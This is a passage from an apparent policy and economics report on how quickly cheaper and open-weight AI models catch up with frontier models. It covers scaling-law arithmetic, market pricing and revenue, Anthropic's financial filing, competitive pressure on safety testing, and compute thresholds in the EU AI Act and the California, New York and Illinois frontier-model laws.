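| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | $70,000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | $340 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | $114 trillion |

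The last column shows that the assumed growth can't continue for long. If the two developers started at $100 million instead, the leader would be spending $7 billion at the peak and $34 trillion after ten years. The leader's spending growth would have to slow well before then, which would help the argument because the two losses would be closer together.

The importance of a given difference in loss is harder to judge. Gundlach and colleagues suggest measuring it by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the difference is largest, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, so the models would still be easy to tell apart long after the difference had started to shrink.

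Gundlach and colleagues also translate loss into MMLU scores. The difference in scores rises and falls much as the difference in loss does. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, because small differences in accuracy compound.

People who only run models may catch up sooner than people who train them. The paper assumes that a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. Developers usually increase a model's size and training text together, so a model nine times as large takes 81 times as much training compute. Better training methods multiply that by 2.8, so the effective compute behind the user's model grows about 230-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's. The user would soon be running the best model available, but only if somebody trains good small models and sells them at close to cost.

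The historical evidence in the paper is weaker than its mathematics. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have moved closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by parameter count, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing. They also doubt that their mathematical model applies when developers train on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning. Their rule describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and these methods can teach a model things that the text doesn't contain.

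### Which measure of ability matters?

Three of the paper's authors later joined a larger team that limited its conclusion. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which measures of performance P would show convergence if one developer's effective compute grew by a factor of a each year and another's by a larger factor b. They call a measure "meek" if, for any such a and b and any starting compute:

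P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t increases

On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, the gap between two developers must eventually vanish as long as performance never falls when compute rises. This is because both developers' scores approach the same maximum.

A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. (The proof also requires that the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually stops switching between speeding up and slowing down.) The reason for this boundary is that the logarithm of compute grows by about log b a year for the leader and log a for the follower, so the ratio between the two logarithms settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a constant difference:

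log(log b ÷ log a) = ln(2.639 ÷ 1.366) ≈ 0.66

The gap therefore stays the same size on a measure that grows exactly as fast as log log C. It widens by the same amount every year if the measure grows with log C, and by more each year if the measure grows with a power of C.

Very few useful measures are likely to grow more slowly than log log C. Increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP, far more than anyone could afford, would raise log log C by only 0.69. In practice, then, whether the gap closes depends on whether the measure that matters has a ceiling.

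Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. That share can't exceed 100%, so she notices less and less difference between the leader's model and a cheap one. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so he keeps benefiting from the leader's larger models.

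Both engineers could be using the same pair of models. If each step of a task fails independently with probability ε, the longest task that an agent completes with probability q has this many steps:

n = log q ÷ log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q ÷ ε

Suppose the follower's error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step while the leader's falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The table gives the results for the two engineers, with q = 50% for the long tasks.

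| | Error per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, at first | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, at first | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.2% | 98.0% | 346 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

The leader's advantage shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 1.9 for the engineer who checks short tasks, but grows from 624 steps to 6,585 for the one who assigns long tasks. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so their errors aren't independent as the example assumes, but it shows how the same improvements can narrow a gap on one measure and widen it on another.

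Chess already shows this split. More compute can keep making a chess program stronger, perhaps indefinitely, but its chance of beating a human can't go above 100%, and any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. A stronger program is therefore no more useful for beating humans, though it always helps against the best rival program.

These results describe only the long run. Even on a measure with a ceiling, the leader may pull ahead for years before the gap narrows, as the 3.3-year and 9-year peaks show. A gap can also keep widening after spending stops growing. If the leader's spending levelled off at 100 times the follower's, a gap in log C would stop growing, but a gap in a measure that rises with a power of C would keep widening as better chips and algorithms helped both developers.

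The same capability can be enough for one use and not for another. A firm that wants every routine contract checked correctly will eventually be able to use a cheap model, but a firm that wants an agent to run a six-month project alone may always prefer the leading model. The measured lags don't reflect this difference, because nearly all of them come from benchmarks with a maximum score. CAISI and Epoch AI partly avoid this problem by estimating an underlying ability that has no maximum, but they still can't separate two models that both answer almost every question correctly.

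### Is the frontier speeding up?

Progress at the frontier has sped up at least once. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. Followers soon copied the approach, so the speedup didn't leave them permanently further behind.

The sharpest sign of a new acceleration is METR's calculation in November 2026 that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since February than it did from 2022 through 2025. The rule in *Meek Models* predicts the opposite, since each further reduction in loss should be harder than the last. Under that rule, if effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, the loss falls at a rate of:

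α × ln(g) × avoidable loss

For the fall to be seven times as fast from the same level, g, the yearly growth factor of OpenAI's effective compute, would have to become g^7. If effective compute had been growing 14-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 100-million-fold a year, or about 2,200-fold if it had been growing threefold.

No company has increased its computing that quickly, so something else must have changed. OpenAI may have found methods that change the relationship between compute and loss. It may also have released several years' worth of delayed improvements at once, as the commenter gw suggests. And because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, a model trained on more or better programming text could improve sharply on this measure without improving as much elsewhere. The record is good evidence that OpenAI made unusual progress in 2026, but weaker evidence that the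 pace will last.

If the new methods stay secret, convergence will take longer. Suppose the leader's algorithms continue to improve 2.8-fold a year but the follower's improve only 1.57-fold, the lowest rate among recent estimates. In the *Meek Models* calculation with α = 0.155, the gap in loss then peaks after 4.2 years instead of 3.3 and is about 76% larger at its peak. After ten years it is 2.7 times as large as it would be with shared methods. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the two still eventually converge on measures with a ceiling unless the follower stops improving.

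AI's growing part in AI research could also help the leaders pull away. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from under 1%, Huxiu reports, and AI agents do 5.7 working days of work each day for the average OpenAI researcher, up from half a day. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their models improve as a result, since an agent can do days of work that a researcher would otherwise have skipped as unimportant.

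Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own AI progress. In October 2026 the company said it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

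Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn, or if it helped the company keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. The October account deserves more weight for now because it came with measurements, and because a company's leaders have reason to present the latest models as the start of something bigger.

Followers can use AI for research too, as Moonshot did with an early version of Kimi K3. But the leaders can use better models before releasing them and run far more copies at once. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American company has over 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. If research progress depends mainly on running many agents and experiments, the difference in computing power will matter more than getting good models a few months later.

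If the frontier sped up, the same lag in time would also mean a larger gap in index points. When the frontier gains 14 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. If the frontier gained 28 points a year and the follower stayed six months behind, it would trail by 14 points, even though it too would be improving twice as fast.

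## What does cheaper competition do to the companies at the frontier?

A company with the best model can charge well above what the model costs to run. Once rivals offer something as good for less, customers have little reason to pay the difference. The leader therefore has a limited time to earn back its development costs, and faster imitation shortens that time.

As an illustration, suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and stops earning anything above its running costs on the day rivals match it. If that takes six months, then to break even the developer has to earn, above running costs:

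$5 billion ÷ 6 months ≈ $830 million a month

If rivals take twelve months to catch up, half as much is enough. Most 2026 measurements put the lag for open-weight models at four to eight months. The amount needed is $1.25 billion a month for a four-month lag and $625 million a month for an eight-month lag.

A model's earnings fade gradually. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models. Among 62 models that ranked in the top tenth for ability when they appeared, the typical one lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year.

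A shrinking share of a fast-growing market can still bring in a lot of money. If the market grows by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5 a year, about as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, a model's lifetime revenue equals roughly six to eight months of sales at its early rate, so the six-month example is fairly realistic. At a 60% profit margin, a model that cost $5 billion would need to be selling at a rate of $13 billion to $16 billion a year one month after launch to pay for itself.

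### Two predictions

Some people expect imitation to drive prices down until investing in the frontier no longer makes sense. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier models, Leicht argues that developers can't withstand distillation by rivals for long, because six months is too short to recover the cost of research. If investors came to agree, progress at the frontier would slow, and so would the progress of any followers that learn from it.

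Others expect buyers to keep paying for the best model. Leicht partly agrees, because a company may need the best AI to compete or to defend itself against hackers. Cheaper training also helps the leaders, who can build a better model for the same money and start a new period of high prices before the last one ends.

Both can be partly right. The price of last year's capability can collapse while customers pay more than ever for this year's.

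### What has happened to prices?

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that older capabilities got five to ten times cheaper each year up to November 2025. They also found that closed models' prices fell slightly faster than open-weight models' prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its sellers have little profit to give up. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the extra fall to closed developers accepting smaller margins, as the first prediction implies they would.

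Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. On OpenRouter, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues observed, and prices of popular models went up as often as down. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, both at about a tenth of its rivals' prices. The rivals' list prices barely changed in the eight weeks after R1's release.

Prices fall mainly because new models offer more for the money, while older models usually keep their prices and lose their customers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that prices fall 71% a year after adjusting for ability, speed and other features.

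Their estimates also show how large a discount a weaker model needs. In their model of demand, a product's appeal depends on its ability k and its price p:

appeal = 2.74 × k − λ × ln(p)

Ability is measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and the frontier rises by about one of these a year. The number λ describes how much buyers care about price. At equal prices, a model one standard deviation better gets about fifteen times the sales (e^2.74). A weaker model can make up for a gap of that size by being cheaper by a factor of:

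e^(2.74 ÷ λ)

Estimates of λ run from 0.69 to about 2, so a model a year behind would have to be between 4 and 53 times cheaper. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because expensive models tend to have advantages that benchmarks miss, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. A model eight months behind would have to be between 2.6 and 15 times cheaper. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which CAISI put about eight months behind, cost a ninth as much per output token as GPT-5.5. A discount that large could plausibly win over many buyers, even though they care a lot about ability.

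Buyers' priorities also depend on the task. In programming, frontier models lost half their share of use in nine weeks as customers moved to better ones. In role-play, losing half took 29 weeks, and in translation their share didn't fall during the first year. Programmers seem to fit the second prediction, while people with easier tasks have less reason to pay for each new model.

### How many customers have followers won?

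The market share of open-weight models is hard to measure, because a company that downloads one may pay its developer nothing. OpenRouter's figures are only partial evidence. In the spring of 2026, only three developers each had more than 5% of paid revenue there. Free services, small models and other products that Zhang and colleagues couldn't match to benchmark data fell from 27% of use before May 2025 to 15% afterwards. The cheapest end of the market therefore lost share on OpenRouter, though some well-known open-weight models aren't in that group.

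Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier model lost in its first year. Many of those models came from other frontier companies, so the losses can't all be due to cheap followers. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a leading company that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year. It also implies that if every closed developer stopped at once, each would lose about 41% to free and open alternatives that kept improving. The 41% figure probably understates the pressure from followers because it leaves out open-weight models that compete as ordinary paid products.

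OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and they include few large companies with negotiated contracts. Evidence on big companies comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, which investigated three American firms that use Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen published the results in November, concluding that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that no American open-weight model offered what the market wanted at the same price.

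IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi.

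These cases show that large companies trust sub-frontier models with everyday work at high volume. They don't show how common this is, because the committees picked the firms and didn't survey the market. They also don't show how much revenue the frontier companies lost, since Airbnb might have automated less if it had needed to pay frontier prices.

Developers of cheaper models don't necessarily gain the revenue that frontier companies lose. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use of Chinese models did not directly fund new ones. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive support from state funds and subsidised computing. It also reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Very low prices might therefore not last. Nvidia can afford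 them for longer, because it gives models away to sell chips. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

### What do Anthropic's accounts show?

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. They allow a more direct test of the two predictions.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
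|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations.

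Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Followers were only months behind throughout that year, so imitation hasn't stopped customers from paying for frontier models. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the money came from customers who pay by the token, with a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by the token can usually leave more easily than those with long contracts.

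There are also signs of price pressure. Anthropic disclosed that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion instead of about $6 billion. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the cause, but Anthropic didn't give a cause in the disclosure.

Anthropic mainly blames its operating loss on renting computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than renting it under long contracts. A company losing its customers to cheap imitators would have little need to rent extra chips at high prices. The slower growth may have more to do with other leading companies than with imitators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because customers disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed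 by OpenAI's Astra.

Most of Anthropic's net loss, which was much larger than its operating loss, came from an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. The adjustment made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares rose in value as the company did, and it had to record the increase as a loss.

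Anthropic's spending commitments are a better guide to what it expects. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and some $70 billion of it, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, is due within twelve months. Investors have also kept funding the company, which raised $65 billion in the spring at a valuation of $965 billion, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

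The threat of imitation hasn't stopped investment in the frontier so far. But commitments this large make Anthropic more vulnerable if the first prediction comes true later, because it would still owe the money after prices fell.

Profits are harder to judge because nobody knows how long the results of research last. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model, which loses value within months, from the data, methods and experience that a developer carries into its next one. They estimate that a developer's lead in ability shrinks by 39 to 50% a year, far more slowly than a single model's share. A company can therefore lose money on one model and recover it on the next. But they also calculate that revenue minus the cost of running models didn't cover the value that models and know-how lost in 2025 at the two closed developers whose finances were known. OpenAI is an exception if its spending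 on running models for free users is excluded.

### How have the leaders responded?

Besides selling smaller models, Anthropic has priced some new versions below the ones they replaced, as its filing shows. Frontier companies' older models also compete with followers' models. The investor Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the typical leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by then several versions old. The cheapest, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. Anthropic didn't give imitation as its reason in the disclosure about discounts, though competition is an obvious reason to lower prices.

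**Hidden reasoning.** Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and a model trained on their output learns more from the working than from the answer alone. A developer that shows customers only a summary of the working gives imitators less to copy. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said it had hidden the full reasoning for several reasons, including users' experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The mention of competitive advantage is the closest any company has come to naming imitation as a reason for one of the four responses described here.

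**Restricted release.** In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI then limited access to a model with similar hacking capabilities. Anthropic said it did this because of the danger of misuse, and Leicht gives the same reason for both decisions. He expects distillation to lead to further restrictions, such as stricter identity checks, but the companies did not give it as a reason for these releases. Limiting access still keeps a model's outputs away from imitators, though the developer gives up sales while the model has few rivals. The House committees cite an American frontier developer's finding that, only five months after Mythos Preview, a Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks about as well.

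**Closer ties to customers.** A model is harder to replace when it is part of a company's daily work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that half of a benchmark lead disappears in six to twelve months, but the cost of switching remains. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which many customers have built into the systems that test and release their software. This is an investment analyst's view, and it doesn't establish that Anthropic built the tool to resist imitation.

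Such ties vary widely in strength. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Among 277 applications that buy through the marketplace OpenRouter, a new frontier model typically became one of the ten most used within a week of being listed there. Companies that check each change carefully probably switch much more slowly.

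### Does the pressure hurry releases or weaken safety work?

A few documented cases link competition to faster releases or less testing, but followers are clearly involved in only one of them. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini within days, although it had already planned to release it around then. His statement is evidence that a follower made OpenAI want to move faster, not that the company cut its safety testing.

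In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models for dangers, down from months previously. Its sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Even if the sources were right, the pressure could have come from other frontier companies rather than from cheaper competitors.

OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month. The new version lets it relax some requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The release of a very capable open-weight model might count as such a release. OpenAI has therefore planned for weakening its safeguards in response to a rival, though the clause alone doesn't show that it has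 done so.

Anthropic's filing also connects safety to competition. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help build future AI. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The filing's statements are about rivals in general, and the rivals most able to overtake Anthropic are other frontier companies.

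The restricted releases of 2026 are evidence against this, since both companies gave up sales for security when followers were only months behind.

Economic theory gives a reason to worry that companies will economise on safety work, even where there are no documented cases. Zhang and colleagues model a developer whose unreleased work keeps improving and who pays a fixed cost for each release, including evaluation and safety work. The developer waits until the improvement is large enough to justify that cost. Spending less on safety work makes smaller, more frequent releases worthwhile, so a company in a close race has an incentive to economise on it. Zhang and colleagues don't measure safety spending, so their work doesn't show whether companies act on this incentive.

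Followers that can catch up only by distilling the leader's model may put less pressure on the leader to shorten testing than rivals that can reach the same level alone. This is conjecture, but the $5 billion example illustrates it. Suppose a rival working independently will match the model in six months whatever the leader does. An extra month of testing then leaves only five months of high prices, and raises the amount the leader has to earn from $830 million a month to $1 billion. If the rival can catch up only by training on the new model's outputs, its six months start at release, so the leader still gets six months of high prices after the extra month of testing.

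## Do laws aimed at frontier developers cover the models that matter?

California, New York and Illinois regulate only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and no open-weight model whose training compute is known has come close to that. The European Union's AI Act applies to much smaller models, but most of its safety duties start at 10^25 FLOP.

### Whom does each law cover?

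California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

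The other two states use the same thresholds in their laws, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the AI Act's two levels. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. This is only an indicator, and a narrow model above the threshold may not count. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the European market. A developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also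 designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

| Law | Models covered | Companies covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Any size | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Any size | The above, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
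| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Any size for basic duties, over $500 million in revenue for the rest | Basic facts about each model, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state |
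| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also need a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The 10^23 threshold is low enough that a model with 1 billion parameters would reach it after about 17 trillion training tokens. Arcee, Ai2 and the Swiss universities have all passed it, though developers that give their models away under a genuinely open licence don't have to supply the technical documentation.

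The higher compute thresholds leave out most sub-frontier developers. Of the thirteen models ranked earlier by pre-training compute, from Inkling down to Talkie, only Inkling passed 10^25 FLOP and none passed 10^26. The state laws also don't cover a rich company that trains below their compute threshold. Nvidia earns far more than $500 million a year, but its largest training run on Epoch AI's list used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

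New York's original law would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, if the developer had spent over $100 million on computing in total, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That might have included Moonshot's models, if Moonshot spent enough and if Anthropic is right that it trained on Claude's outputs. The amended law has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced the spending test with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's sales averaged about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

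### What counts as training compute?

Whether a model crosses the EU's systemic-risk threshold can depend on how its compute is counted. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. The EU also counts post-training, which industry observers put at 10 to 20% of the total for recent models, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). V4-Pro is therefore probably over the threshold. But the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer this close could honestly report a figure on either side.

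According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer calculating a model's training compute must include the compute it used to generate training text, even text it later discarded, but not the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic text. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical text and report different totals, because one generated the text and the other downloaded it. The guidelines also exclude compute used for failed experiments.

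The state definitions don't mention synthetic text. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count it, and whether they should count work twice when a failed run restarts from an earlier checkpoint. If states answer differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Any fixed limit also gives developers a reason to arrange their training to stay just below it, for instance by splitting up a run.

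### How a fixed threshold ages

If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, then after t years, what used to take 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ 2.8^t

At a 2.8-fold yearly decline, the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model falls to 10^25 FLOP after log 10 ÷ log 2.8 ≈ 2.2 years, and to 10^24 after about 4.5 years. Counting from January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, a developer could match the least capable models the law was written for with 10^25 FLOP by spring 2028 and with 10^24 by mid-2030. Even a company as small as Arcee has already trained a model at the 10^24 scale.

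The dates depend heavily on the rate. Each tenfold drop takes about five years at 1.57-fold a year, the lowest of the recent estimates, but one year at tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess.

Some models below the line already match models above it. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's capability index, although Grok 4 is probably above the line and Kimi K2.5 is far below it.

Models below the 10^26 FLOP threshold can also be dangerous, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Z.ai hasn't published that model's training compute, but if it activates 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5.1 does, it would have needed over 400 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach the threshold. That is about nine times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4.1 Flash, so the state laws almost certainly don't apply to GLM-5.3.

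### More models cross the line each year

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. At the price and speed of the chips in the Covenant-72B run, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $350 million. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year, the same amount will cost about $65 million in five years, roughly what Cursor may have spent on training Composer 2.

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that may be above it, when the EU guidelines came out in July 2025. At about the same time, 33 models were above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26.

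Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with few technical experts will spread their attention over models that are no longer remarkable, and that the rules will burden small companies. The revenue test reduces that burden in the three states, because a small company that crosses 10^26 has only the basic duties. In New York, the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The EU has no revenue test, so a startup that crosses 10^25 has the same systemic-risk duties as Google unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception.

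The EU's compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. By 2028, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may be far behind the frontier but still fall under the EU's strictest rules, while one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may fall outside those rules despite being more dangerous than anything available when the law was passed.

### Who is responsible for a model with many contributors?

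Covenant-72B was trained with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly five times the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model but only about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a two-hundredth of the American threshold. Many independent participants supplied the chips, so it is less clear who has to meet the EU's requirements.

When several parties develop a model together, the EU guidelines typically treat the coordinator, or else the group itself, as the provider (the party with the legal duties), according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Covenant AI organised the run and presented the model, so it is the most likely provider if the model is on the European market. The people who lent chips probably have no duties, because they didn't release the model under their own names.

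Treating the coordinator as the provider works less well if the coordinator leaves. A provider has to keep a model's documentation up to date, but Covenant AI has left the project to other people. If a future run had no coordinator, the provider would be the group that trained the model, which might have no address, bank account or legal existence. So far, though, every large run over the internet has had a company behind it.

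New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, so a loose network could in principle be a frontier developer. California's act contains no such definition. A network might still avoid the stricter duties, because the revenue test combines revenue only across companies under common control, and volunteers have no common owner. The laws would cover a network only once its training run reached 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs over the internet keep growing about fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, one will reach that size around 2029.

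### When does changing a model make a company responsible for it?

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties cover only the changes it made, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the company has all the systemic-risk duties.

Cursor appears to be well over this limit. A third of Kimi K2.5's training compute is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor seems to have used about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to turn that model into Composer 2. That amount alone is also above the systemic-risk threshold. If these estimates are right, Cursor has stricter duties in Europe for Composer 2 than Moonshot has for Kimi K2.5. In California, neither model would make its developer a frontier developer.

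Thomson Reuters is probably well under the limit. It trained its Qwen model on another 200 billion tokens, which would reach a third of the original compute only if Alibaba had used 600 billion or fewer. Alibaba almost certainly used many times that, because current models of this size typically train on more than 10 trillion.

Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute the original took. They then compare their own compute with a third of the relevant threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Thomson Reuters' extra pre-training alone took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the original developer doesn't publish its compute, a company can therefore become a provider by making a modification that would be too small to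 count if the figure were known.

The share of compute is also a poor guide to danger. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Someone who deliberately strips them from an open-weight model may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute, far too little to count as a provider under the one-third rule.

In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is less clear whether a company that trains another developer's frontier model a little further is one. The law requires a frontier developer to have used enough compute itself, but it also counts the original training run toward the total.

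### Improvements that no training threshold counts

A model can become more capable without any further training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe three ways this happens:

- **Inference gains** come from letting a model work longer on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
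- **Systems gains** come from tools and from software that directs the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gains** come from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

Training thresholds miss all three. Under New York law, a company that builds a powerful hacking agent on someone else's model has no duties as a frontier developer, even if the agent is much more dangerous than the model alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a system of many small models could be as dangerous as one large model, although each is below the threshold.

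Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what tools and extra computing can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used frontier or near-frontier models. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on frontier models. This matters most for sub-frontier models, since anyone with the weights can add tools and computing without the developer knowing.

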